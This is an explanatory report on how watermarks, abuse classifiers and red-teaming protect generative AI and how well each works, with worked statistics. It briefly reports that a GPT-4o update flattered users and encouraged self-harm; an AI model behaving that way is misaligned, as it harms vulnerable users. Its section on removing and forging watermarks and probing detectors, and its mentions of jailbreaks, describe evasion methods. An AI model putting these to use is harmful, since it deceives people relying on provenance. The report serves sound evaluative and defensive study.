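# Watermarking, abuse classifiers and red-teaming as safeguards for generative AI: what they catch and what they miss

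## What are the three safeguards, and how can one tell whether they work?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video and sound. Most requests are harmless, but the same systems can produce faked photographs of real people, sexual images of children, scam messages and instructions for weapons. Companies that offer these systems to the public rely on three technical safeguards in particular. Watermarking adds a mark to what a model produces so that others can recognise it later. Abuse classifiers are models that detect abuse so that the company can block it. In red-teaming, a company attacks its own systems to find faults before abusers do. Developers also remove harmful material from the training data and train models to refuse harmful requests. The better these measures work, the less is left for the three safeguards to catch.

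A watermark is a signal placed in the content (in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words) that a matching detector can read. Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file that record how it was made, following the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image* that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it on purpose. A watermark can survive some copying and compression because it is part of the content. Both can help identify where content came from, but they can't detect all AI-made content, because a picture without a mark may still come from a model whose owner marks nothing.

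Viewers normally see neither of these. What they can see is a label, a notice saying that AI made or altered the content. (The moving mark on videos downloaded from OpenAI's *Sora 2*, a video generator, is closer to a label in this vocabulary, although the company calls it a visible watermark.)

An abuse classifier is a model that scores a request, an answer or a whole conversation for signs of prohibited use. The free classifier described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or self-harm. Hash matching is simpler. It compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it can find only files that have already been listed. Providers use the two together. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company matches hashes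 to find known abuse images and runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to find images that may be new.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, organised or invited by a developer, to make a system fail so that its faults can be found and fixed. Much of the work is looking for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited questions, so it is far more useful to an abuser than a trick that works once. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault. The bank might give its testers lockpicks if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears people who might talk their way in, but testers given only lockpicks will learn little about the staff. A red team likewise works from a threat model, a description of who might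 attack, how, and what would count as harm, and faults outside that description tend to stay hidden.

### The path of one request

By the time someone uploads a photograph of a colleague to ChatGPT and asks for a sexual version of it, red-teaming has already taken place. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers a comparable image generator, describes specialist teams and recruited staff who attacked the model throughout its development, early enough for problems to be fixed before launch. Red-teaming is repeated with each update because a more capable model can do new kinds of damage. The findings can also help improve the other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks before the release of GPT-5.6, and that the company then extended its safeguards to cover more of them.

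OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how the system handles the request. A language model first compares the request with the company's policies, and the system refuses it if the model finds a violation. Otherwise the request goes to the image system, where a separate safety model checks the wording and the uploaded photograph and can stop generation. The safety model also checks any picture the image model produces before the user sees it. Only a picture that passes every check reaches the user, with C2PA metadata attached and an invisible watermark in its pixels from SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system. After that, these marks are the only safeguard that stays with the picture, and they have no effect until somebody checks for them.

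Some safeguards act after the model has answered. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated review of past conversations with human review, and it suspends accounts in some cases of continuing misuse.

Other providers follow a similar order. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) also lists filters on the prompt and on the output. Text models have refusals, then classifiers, then later review. They differ at the end because text copied out of a chat window carries no metadata, so the only mark that could go with it is a watermark in the choice of words.

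OpenAI tested Images 2.5 and its checks together, using prompts written to produce prohibited pictures. With the larger of the two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% resulted in a prohibited picture being shown. The image model itself produced something harmless for 87.7% of the prompts for hateful content, but for only 10.4% of those for sexual content, where the checks had to stop nearly all the rest.

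OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports each layer's catch rate separately for the previous version. Of 685 prohibited pictures, the check on the picture caught 87.3% and the check on the prompt caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27. If the two checks failed independently, one would expect about 20 misses, so they may share a few blind spots. A second safeguard helps most when it fails on different cases from the first.

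### Why an open-weight model can run without them

All of these checks run on the provider's computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer can ship classifiers with the weights, but they are separate programs, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Adding a watermark or metadata to a finished picture is also a separate step, which someone running the model at home can leave out. Black Forest Labs offers its FLUX image models both as a hosted service and as downloads. According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company applies filters and provenance metadata on the hosted service. It gives people who download the models filters, a licence that requires their use, and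 links to the C2PA standard.

Red-teaming is a partial exception, since a developer can attack a model before release and train it to correct the faults, and the downloaded model keeps the effects of that training. Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test its models and those of competitors with nearly 4,000 prompts for sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. It reports that targeted training removed 77 to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions. But the test could not measure what happens when someone retrains the model, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards.

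A developer also cannot fix flaws in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues estimate is downloaded more than three million times a month. Such models are an obvious alternative for someone whom a hosted service has refused. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, estimate that the best closed models lead them by less than a year.

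### Four levels of evidence

A safeguard can work in at least four senses: it succeeds in a laboratory test, it succeeds in daily use, somebody acts on what it finds, or harm decreases. The table gives the kind of result that would count as evidence at each level.

| Level | Watermarks and Content Credentials | Abuse classifiers | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | The detector reads the mark after cropping or compression | The classifier catches most prohibited requests in a test set | Testers find faults |
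| Daily use | Files in circulation still carry a readable mark | The classifier catches real abusers without flagging too many other people | The faults are ones that real abusers would use |
| Action | A platform checks for the mark and shows a label | The provider blocks the request, suspends the account or reports it | The developer fixes the fault |
| Harm | Fewer people are victims of deception | Fewer people suffer abuse | Fewer attacks succeed |

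Most published figures belong in the top row of the table. They are useful because a safeguard that fails an easy test is unlikely to do better against determined people. But each lower row adds a condition that those tests did not include.

OpenAI warns in both image system cards that its test prompts do not reflect what users normally send. A fixed set of prompts also becomes outdated as attackers try new methods, a limitation that CSET notes in many of the red-teaming tools it surveyed. A catch rate also depends on what the model produces. In the Images 2.0 test, the two checks caught 87.5% of prohibited pictures in the slower "thinking" mode, compared with 96.1% in the other mode. Yet about 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes, because the model produced prohibited pictures in only 6.7% of attempts in thinking mode, compared with 22.0% in the other.

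However good a detector is, people and organisations still have to act on its results. In 2025 Gowal and colleagues reported that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, while the service for checking them was open to trusted testers. A watermark does little for viewers if almost none of them can check for it. Similarly, a classifier may flag content that no one has time to review, and a red team may report problems to a developer who has already set the launch date.

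Harm is the hardest level to establish. The owner of a suspended account can open another or move to an open-weight model, and a viewer can read a label and still believe the video. To know whether a safeguard reduced harm, one would need to count the harm and estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks, as does evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

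Poor results under attack also do not prove that a safeguard fails in everyday use. A watermark that an expert can remove in the laboratory may stay on most pictures in circulation, because most people never try to remove it. Such results are evidence that a safeguard will fail against determined abusers, but much weaker evidence that it will fail against casual ones.

### Misses, false alarms and rare abuse

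Two numbers describe how well a classifier or detector performs. The true positive rate is the share of cases it should flag that it does flag, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. The classifier gives each case a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it flags a case. Lowering this threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent people. A better classifier can catch more abuse without flagging more innocent people, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

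Adding safeguards also blocks more acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers an earlier image generator, which the company tested on conversations its red-teamers had written. With only prompt and image blocking, the system avoided prohibited output in 95.5% of cases and allowed 94.1% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI also counted the chat model's own refusals, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. Whether the 1.6-point gain justifies the 8.5-point loss depends on how harmful the prohibited images are and how many users ask for them.

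The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends on how common abuse is, as well as on the classifier's error rates. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are abusive, and its classifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag about 95 abusive requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be abusive.

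| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent requests | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier catches 95 of the 100. It also flags about 10,000 innocent requests, so that of some 10,095 flags only 95, or 0.94%, are right. Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the precision. If *p* is the share of requests that are abusive (the base rate), *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

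precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

With abuse this rare, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate. Raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% would lift precision only to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could flag only about one in 105,000 innocent requests.

Real base rates vary widely by type of abuse. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed a sample of ordinary user conversations through the new model and estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would not violate the harassment policy, even before any other safeguard. That is about one violation in 2,100 outputs. At that rate, the classifier in the example would be right in about 31% of its flags, a higher share than before because the abuse is more common.

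Actual detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One of them ranked a random attack above a random innocent run about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of all runs and the threshold was set to catch four in five of them, it still gave 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts would be right. The mix of innocent runs mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because several detectors went off more often on harmless runs that resembled attacks. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors of AI-generated images, a combination of several detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single one. If 1% of images were synthetic, about 57% of the single detector's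 alerts would be right, compared with about 13% of the combination's.

Whether automatic blocking is acceptable depends on what the block does to the user. In the example, the system refuses 10,000 innocent requests. That is a nuisance, but it affects one request in a thousand, and most of those users can rephrase. Suspending the account behind every flag would be indefensible, since 99 in 100 suspensions would fall on innocent users. Heavy users would face the greatest risk, because someone who sends 1,000 innocent requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors occur at random.

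Human reviewers can separate the 95 real cases from the 10,000 false flags, but at one minute per flag this takes 168 hours, and only one flag in 106 is a real case. ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion messages a day as of mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A false positive rate of 0.1% on that volume would produce 2.5 million false flags a day, which would take about 5,200 full-time reviewers to check at the same pace.

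Providers therefore rarely send every flag to a person. Some use a second, more careful classifier to check only what the first has flagged. Suppose the second catches 95% of the abuse that reaches it and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The 10,095 flags then fall to about 190, of which 90 are right, but five more cases of abuse are missed. The 1% is optimistic, because innocent requests that one classifier wrongly flagged are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged by the next. Anthropic's design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) follows this pattern, with a check that takes little compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger one. Google's Content Safety API, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to developers, uses the classifier's score to rank images so that people review the most likely cases first. Providers can also look where abuse is more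 common, because the same flag is more likely to be right there. OpenAI, for example, treats accounts that it has assessed as higher risk differently from the rest.

These calculations need error rates and an estimate of how common the abuse is, and people outside the company that built a classifier seldom have them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an engineer choosing a tool for detecting child abuse images typically cannot find out what kind of material the vendor trained it on, let alone what share of AI-generated abuse images it misses.

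## How are images, video and sound watermarked, and what does the mark survive?

Unlike a check on a prompt, which has to work only once, on the provider's own computers, a mark has to keep working after the file leaves them, through screenshots, crops, uploads and sometimes deliberate attempts to remove it. Developers use visible logos, Content Credentials and invisible watermarks, often all on the same file.

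When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, every video had a visible logo, a small cloud with cartoon eyes, and carried Content Credentials in its file. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Within days, half a dozen websites were offering to remove the logo. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* describes a test of three of them, all of which removed it cleanly in seconds. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, called this predictable because removal tools had appeared within hours of earlier launches, but he still thought the logo was worth having. Google made the visible mark on Gemini's images optional in August 2026 but kept the invisible ones, TechRadar reported.

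Content Credentials are signed records of how a file was made and edited. A program that creates or edits a file writes down what it did and adds a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. It then signs the whole record with a secret key. Other software can check the signature to confirm who signed the record, and recalculate the hash to see whether the file has changed since. The reader still has to trust the signer, and a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen that shows a generated image.

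The same method can also authenticate real photographs, which a watermark on AI output cannot do. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs pictures as it takes them, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*. But because people can strip this metadata, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, concludes that it cannot solve the problem of detecting synthetic images. As a partial fix, the standard allows a watermark in the picture to link to a stored copy of the lost metadata.

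| Mark | What it records | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | The product that made the file | Cropping or retouching |
| Content Credentials | Who signed the file, and how they made or edited it | A screenshot, software that drops metadata, or deliberate deletion |
| Invisible watermark | That a participating company's tool made or edited the file, sometimes with a short code | Very heavy editing, redrawing by another model, or an attack on the mark itself |

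### How SynthID-Image adds and reads a mark

Google introduced SynthID in August 2023, and Gowal and colleagues describe the image version in detail. After the image model produces a picture, a separate neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels very slightly. Another network, the decoder, later examines a picture and returns a score for the presence of the mark. The decoder doesn't need the original picture or the prompt.

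Engineers train the encoder and decoder together. The encoder marks a picture, a random edit such as a crop or a rotation alters both the marked and the unmarked version, and the decoder has to tell which is which. In symbols, the engineers look for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise the average of

ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

*x* is a picture, τ is the random edit, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". *d* measures how different two pictures look to a person, and ε limits that difference so the mark stays invisible.

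Some other schemes add the mark during generation, usually by altering the random noise from which the picture starts. This can leave quality unchanged, but the mark is then specific to one image model, so a company with many models would need many detectors. An encoder that runs after generation works with any model, but it slightly changes every picture and adds computing time, which Google aims to keep below 10% of generation time.

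The encoder can also hide a string of bits, called the payload, which can identify the model or partner company behind a picture. Many schemes detect their mark by counting how many payload bits match an expected string, but SynthID-Image has a separate signal for detection. Gowal and colleagues tested both methods on SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. After the harshest combinations of edits, they detected 98.1% of marked pictures using the separate signal and about 92% by counting bits.

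Recovering the whole payload is harder still. SynthID-O hides 136 bits, and after edits of random strength the decoder read 99.59% of them correctly. If errors were spread randomly across bits and pictures, it would read all 136 correctly in 57% of pictures. Errors are probably concentrated in the most damaged pictures, which would raise that figure. Designers can also repeat information across several bits so that the message survives some errors.

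To turn a score into a verdict, Google compares it with the scores of pictures known to have no mark. With *n* such pictures,

*p* = (1 + the number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

The detector reports a mark only if *p* is no higher than the false positive rate that Google will accept. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 unmarked reference pictures, because a picture that scores above all 999 gets the lowest possible *p*, 1/1,000. The limit on false positives depends on the reference pictures resembling the ones that people later submit.

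Google can make the same comparison with pictures that do carry the mark. When a score doesn't clearly fit either group, the system can abstain. Abstaining lets Google limit both false alarms and misses, but some pictures get no answer.

Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it cannot recall pictures already in circulation. It must therefore keep detecting every version of the mark that its encoders have used, and any weakness in an old version remains in the pictures that carry it. For this reason, Gowal and colleagues consider attacks more urgent if only a new encoder could stop them.

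### The price of a stronger mark

A stronger pattern survives more editing but is easier to see. A longer payload leaves less of the small, invisible change for each bit. Without a better method, designers can improve quality, robustness or payload size only at the expense of the others.

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026) measured part of this trade-off in *SERUM*, for a scheme that marks the starting noise. They varied the strength of the mark and tested detection at a 1% false positive rate, both on unedited pictures and on pictures altered by eight kinds of edit. They measured quality with a standard score of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs, so lower is better.

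| Strength of the mark | Average true positive rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.43 |
| 0.1 | 78.49% | 18.91 |
| 0.5 | 99.75% | 19.24 |
| 0.7 | 99.90% | 20.82 |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 0.5 increased detection by 21 percentage points and lowered quality by 0.33 points. Raising it again to 0.7 increased detection by another 0.15 percentage points and lowered quality by nearly five times as much as the first increase did.

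Automatic scores of this kind can miss flaws that people notice at once, so Google relies mainly on human raters. In its comparison, raters made 10,000 judgments per scheme about whether pictures had visible flaws, half on marked pictures and half on unmarked ones. StegaStamp, an older scheme, survived noise and loss of quality almost perfectly but added the most visible flaws.

Black-and-white photographs, simple logos and nearly uniform images are difficult to watermark because they have little room to hide a mark, and a developer may decide to leave the hardest ones unmarked. Small edits are also a problem. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that a change such as recolouring a small flower in the background may be too slight for SynthID to mark and detect. A picture edited with Google's own AI may therefore carry no readable mark.

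### How the mark holds up in ordinary use

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven versions of rival schemes on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of edit, including crops, rotations, filters, compression, noise and overlaid text, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting. They set each detector's threshold so that its false positive rate averaged 0.1% across the harshest edits. SynthID-O performed best overall, followed by Meta's WAM.

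| Edits | SynthID-O, true positive rate | WAM, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30, harshest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations of edits, harshest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These figures are impressive, but Google DeepMind built SynthID-O, chose the edits and ran the test. It had also designed its system to withstand similar edits, which may explain part of the gap. The benchmark used the kind of edits that a phone or social media app makes, so it is much weaker evidence of how the mark would hold up against someone determined to remove it.

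Independent reports mostly agree that Google's SynthID mark survives ordinary handling. Ars Technica's verdict in 2026 was *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break*, and a French account of the article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, adds that the mark proved particularly resistant to edits and compression. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in a viral picture that appeared to show Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. The mark had survived screenshots across platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Such cases show that a mark can survive real sharing, but not how often it does, because fakes that have lost their marks don't lead to reports like these.

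Watermark checks have also produced false alarms and contradictory answers. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI in it, but reported none in a third test. In July Schenk (2026) described in *Warning* how Gemini contradicted its earlier result for the same video. Gemini seemed to be mixing up results within a chat, which would be a fault in the chatbot and not in the watermark, but users who rely on the chatbot still get a wrong answer.

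In October 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had flagged as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them denied this. Full Fact cautiously called the images "apparently real", and Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Even a correct detection can mislead. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that Google told the charity the mark cannot show whether AI created a whole picture or changed part of an existing one. A genuine news photograph retouched with Google's tools can therefore give the same result as an image made entirely by AI.

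### Removal and forgery

An attacker may want to remove a mark so that a fake passes as real, or forge one so that a real picture passes as fake. To remove a mark, an attacker can apply ordinary edits to an extreme degree or pass the picture through another generative model, which redraws it and may lose the mark. An attacker can also analyze many marked pictures statistically to learn what the mark looks like.

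Kociszewski and colleagues tested five schemes against seven versions of the redrawing attack, again at a 1% false positive rate. Their own scheme, SERUM, detected 90.87% of marked pictures on average, but only 58.20% in the hardest version. The next best, RingID, averaged 65.40%. Stable Signature detected 1.18%, about the same as flagging 1% of pictures at random. It had detected about 91% in the test with everyday edits, so a good score on that kind of test is poor evidence that a mark will survive deliberate removal.

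SERUM's figures come from its developers, who tested it on older versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and allowed ten times as many false positives as Google did. They left SynthID out of the comparison. Gowal and colleagues say they trained SynthID-Image to resist weak redrawing models, but their benchmark has no results for this. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks expensive for people who can't see inside the system.

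Outside evidence suggests that Google's SynthID withstands attacks less well than ordinary edits. University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that a statistical attack worked more than half the time on several watermarks, including SynthID. Separately, a developer claims to have reverse-engineered SynthID, according to techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, but the claim rests on the developer's own measurements, and Google disputes it.

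Opening a detector to the public may make watermarks easier to remove, because an attacker can use its answers to work out where the line between "marked" and "unmarked" lies. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, showed this weakness in an earlier defence, which hid the line behind a single secret transformation of the data from which the picture is generated. Its designers had proved it secure only against attackers without access to a detector. Lee and Chang recovered the secret with a batch of queries, which would have made the defence useless for every later picture too.

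Their replacement adds a fresh secret for each picture, so learning about one does not help with the next. They prove that an efficient attacker with a limit on how much it can alter a picture can do essentially no better than someone who adds random noise with a limit √2 times as large (about 41% more). Because the guarantee is relative to random noise, a mark that plain noise can destroy would still be easy to remove. The proof also assumes that the attacker sends all the queries together instead of adapting each one to the last answer. Google's public detector has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software, which slows such attacks, although Lee and Chang point out that an attacker could spread a batch of queries over many accounts.

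Forgery matters because a false mark could discredit genuine evidence. SynthID-Image makes the pattern depend on the image, so a mark taken from one image should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest storing a compact fingerprint of every generated image and accepting a mark only if the image matches a stored fingerprint. OpenAI's search tools for Sora use a related idea. Fingerprinting and watermarking can each catch what the other misses, but as the collection grows, fingerprints need more storage and chance matches become more common.

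### Video and sound

Google DeepMind (2024) extended its image and audio methods to video by marking every frame, so a short clip cut from a longer video should still carry the mark. For sound, SynthID alters the recording's frequency components. The detector shows which segments of a file carry a mark, which helps when someone has spliced real and generated material together.

A fake video can carry separate marks in its picture and its sound. Full Fact found both in four Facebook videos that appeared to show Muslims praying on busy British streets. Having two marks helps if someone replaces the soundtrack or takes only the audio. But there is less published research on video and audio marks than on image marks, and the figures for SynthID-O don't cover video or audio.

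### Who can check, and what a clean result means

In its first years, SynthID covered little beyond Google's own output. Nvidia adopted it in 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI, the South Korean company Kakao and the AI voice company ElevenLabs announced that they would too. This was a large change for images because one detector could now recognise pictures from two of the biggest providers. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that SynthID will soon work with Apple's models too.

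Google first gave its watermark detector to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers, then added checks to the Gemini app, its search engine and the Chrome browser. On 7 October 2026 it opened a website where anyone who signs in can check an image, a video or a sound file, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Accounts that describe a waiting list are now out of date.

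*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector's front page lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as the companies whose media it can detect. Google gives no accuracy rates there and acknowledges that in very rare cases the detector may find a mark in a file that never had one. Google counts about a million checks a day across its services. If half of them involved unmarked files, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 500 false alarms a day.

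The number of marked files is growing far faster than the number of checks. Google's count of marked images and videos rose from more than 100 billion in May 2026 to more than 180 billion by October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). That is roughly 570 million new items a day, or about 570 for every check. Most are presumably harmless pictures that nobody has reason to doubt.

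When the website finds nothing, it reports "Watermark not detected". The picture may have come from a camera, from a model without SynthID, or from a participating company before it joined. It is also possible that an AI edit was too small to mark, or that somebody damaged or removed the mark. The site carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector", but Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that such tools will still give people false confidence in whatever appears genuine.

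Suppose a picture has an even chance of being AI-made, and a detector can find a mark in 40% of AI-made pictures. If the detector finds no mark, the chance that the picture is AI-made falls from 50% to about 38%. But people who plan to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark. If only 5% of their AI-made pictures carry a readable mark, finding none lowers the chance from 50% to about 49%.

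## How is text watermarked, and why is the mark easier to lose?

A photograph has millions of pixels, and an encoder can change them all slightly without anyone noticing. Text has much less room for a hidden mark. Readers see every letter, so the mark has to lie in the choice of words, and a short answer contains only a few hundred choices. Anyone who rewrites the answer makes most of those choices again, which can remove the mark.

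A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. 200 tokens come to about 150 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, while "sugary" is not, and readers rarely care which of the likely words they get.

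A watermark uses that indifference by letting a secret key influence which word is drawn. A detector with the same key can later check whether the words match the key more often than chance would explain. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the language model.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known version in 2023. Before each new token, the software calculates a number from the secret key and the previous token. It uses this number to sort the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens so they come up more often. The lists depend on the previous token, so no word is always green. Someone writing without the key will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts.

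The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text would contain about γ*T* green tokens by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number. So *z* measures how many standard deviations *G* is above the expected count.

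With γ = 0.5, unmarked passages of 200 tokens contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 in a passage, *z* is about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high. If somebody then rewrites the passage and only 110 green tokens are left, *z* falls to about 1.4, which roughly 9% of unmarked passages would reach. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% needs a *z* of about 2.3, or 117 green tokens here, so it would miss the rewritten passage.

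Longer passages are also easier to detect, because *z* grows with the square root of *T* if the share of green tokens stays the same. A 50-token passage with the same 65% share of green tokens has a *z* of only 2.1. The rewritten passage, with 55%, would have to be about 540 tokens long before a detector could flag it at the 1% level.

This method makes the model use green words more often than it otherwise would. Strengthening the preference makes the mark easier to detect but the text worse. Most newer methods avoid this by keeping the probabilities the same on average and changing only the source of the randomness used to choose each word.

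### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's method for watermarking text. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and picks the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie.

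Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4. Both candidates will be "overcast" 36% of the time and "grey" 16% of the time. The key can only make a difference in the other 48% of cases, when the two candidates differ. A random key is equally likely to produce any of these four sets of scores:

| Scores from the key | Chance that "overcast" wins | Chance that the winner has a score of 1 |
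|---|---|---|
| "overcast" 1, "grey" 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| "overcast" 0, "grey" 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| both 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| both 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Averaged over keys, "overcast" is still chosen 60% of the time, just as it would be without a watermark. But the chosen token has an average score of 0.62, while a token written without the key would average 0.5. Over a few hundred tokens, a detector can measure that difference.

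In Google's experiments, the tournament usually had 30 rounds, each with its own set of scores, and the winners of one round met in the next. More rounds provide more evidence per token, but each adds less than the one before because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice of tokens. On one of Google's smaller models, the 30 rounds made generation 0.57% slower.

A watermark that leaves text unchanged on average can still alter it in some respects. With one fixed key, the watermark always favours the same next words after the same few tokens. This could make a model repeat itself, so the software skips the watermark when a sequence of preceding tokens recurs within an answer. Different answers to the same prompt also become somewhat more alike.

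To find out whether users would notice the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side had no clear preference either. These results are good evidence that the mark doesn't make answers worse, but they don't show how often a detector would find it after people had copied, shortened or edited those answers.

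### Why short, factual and code-like text carries little signal

In a one-round tournament between two tokens with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the winner's average score exceeds 0.5 by *p*(1 − *p*)/2. This excess is 0.12 for "overcast" and "grey", but about 0.005 when one token has a probability of 99%. Since evidence grows with the square root of length, a text of such near-certain tokens would have to be almost 600 times as long to provide the same evidence.

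Factual text contains many tokens like this. In another of Anthropic's examples, the only right way to continue "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is with "Mathematica", so the watermark has no choice to influence. Code is similar because one wrong symbol can break a program, although its comments leave some freedom. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger, more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can have the same effect. The mark may therefore become harder to detect as models improve.

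OpenAI reported that, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector for its textGrain watermark found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI described the results for mathematics as "substantially lower". Fake reviews, scam messages and political comments are often shorter than 200 tokens. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content doesn't require a watermark in texts that short, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*.

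### Which companies mark text

Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and was the main company doing so until 2026. Other large providers followed after an EU duty to mark AI-generated text took effect on 2 August 2026.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its watermark that month. It uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models covered, which by early December ranged from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark applies in the company's apps, its coding tool and products that other companies build on Claude, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Text from six older models may not carry a reliable mark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

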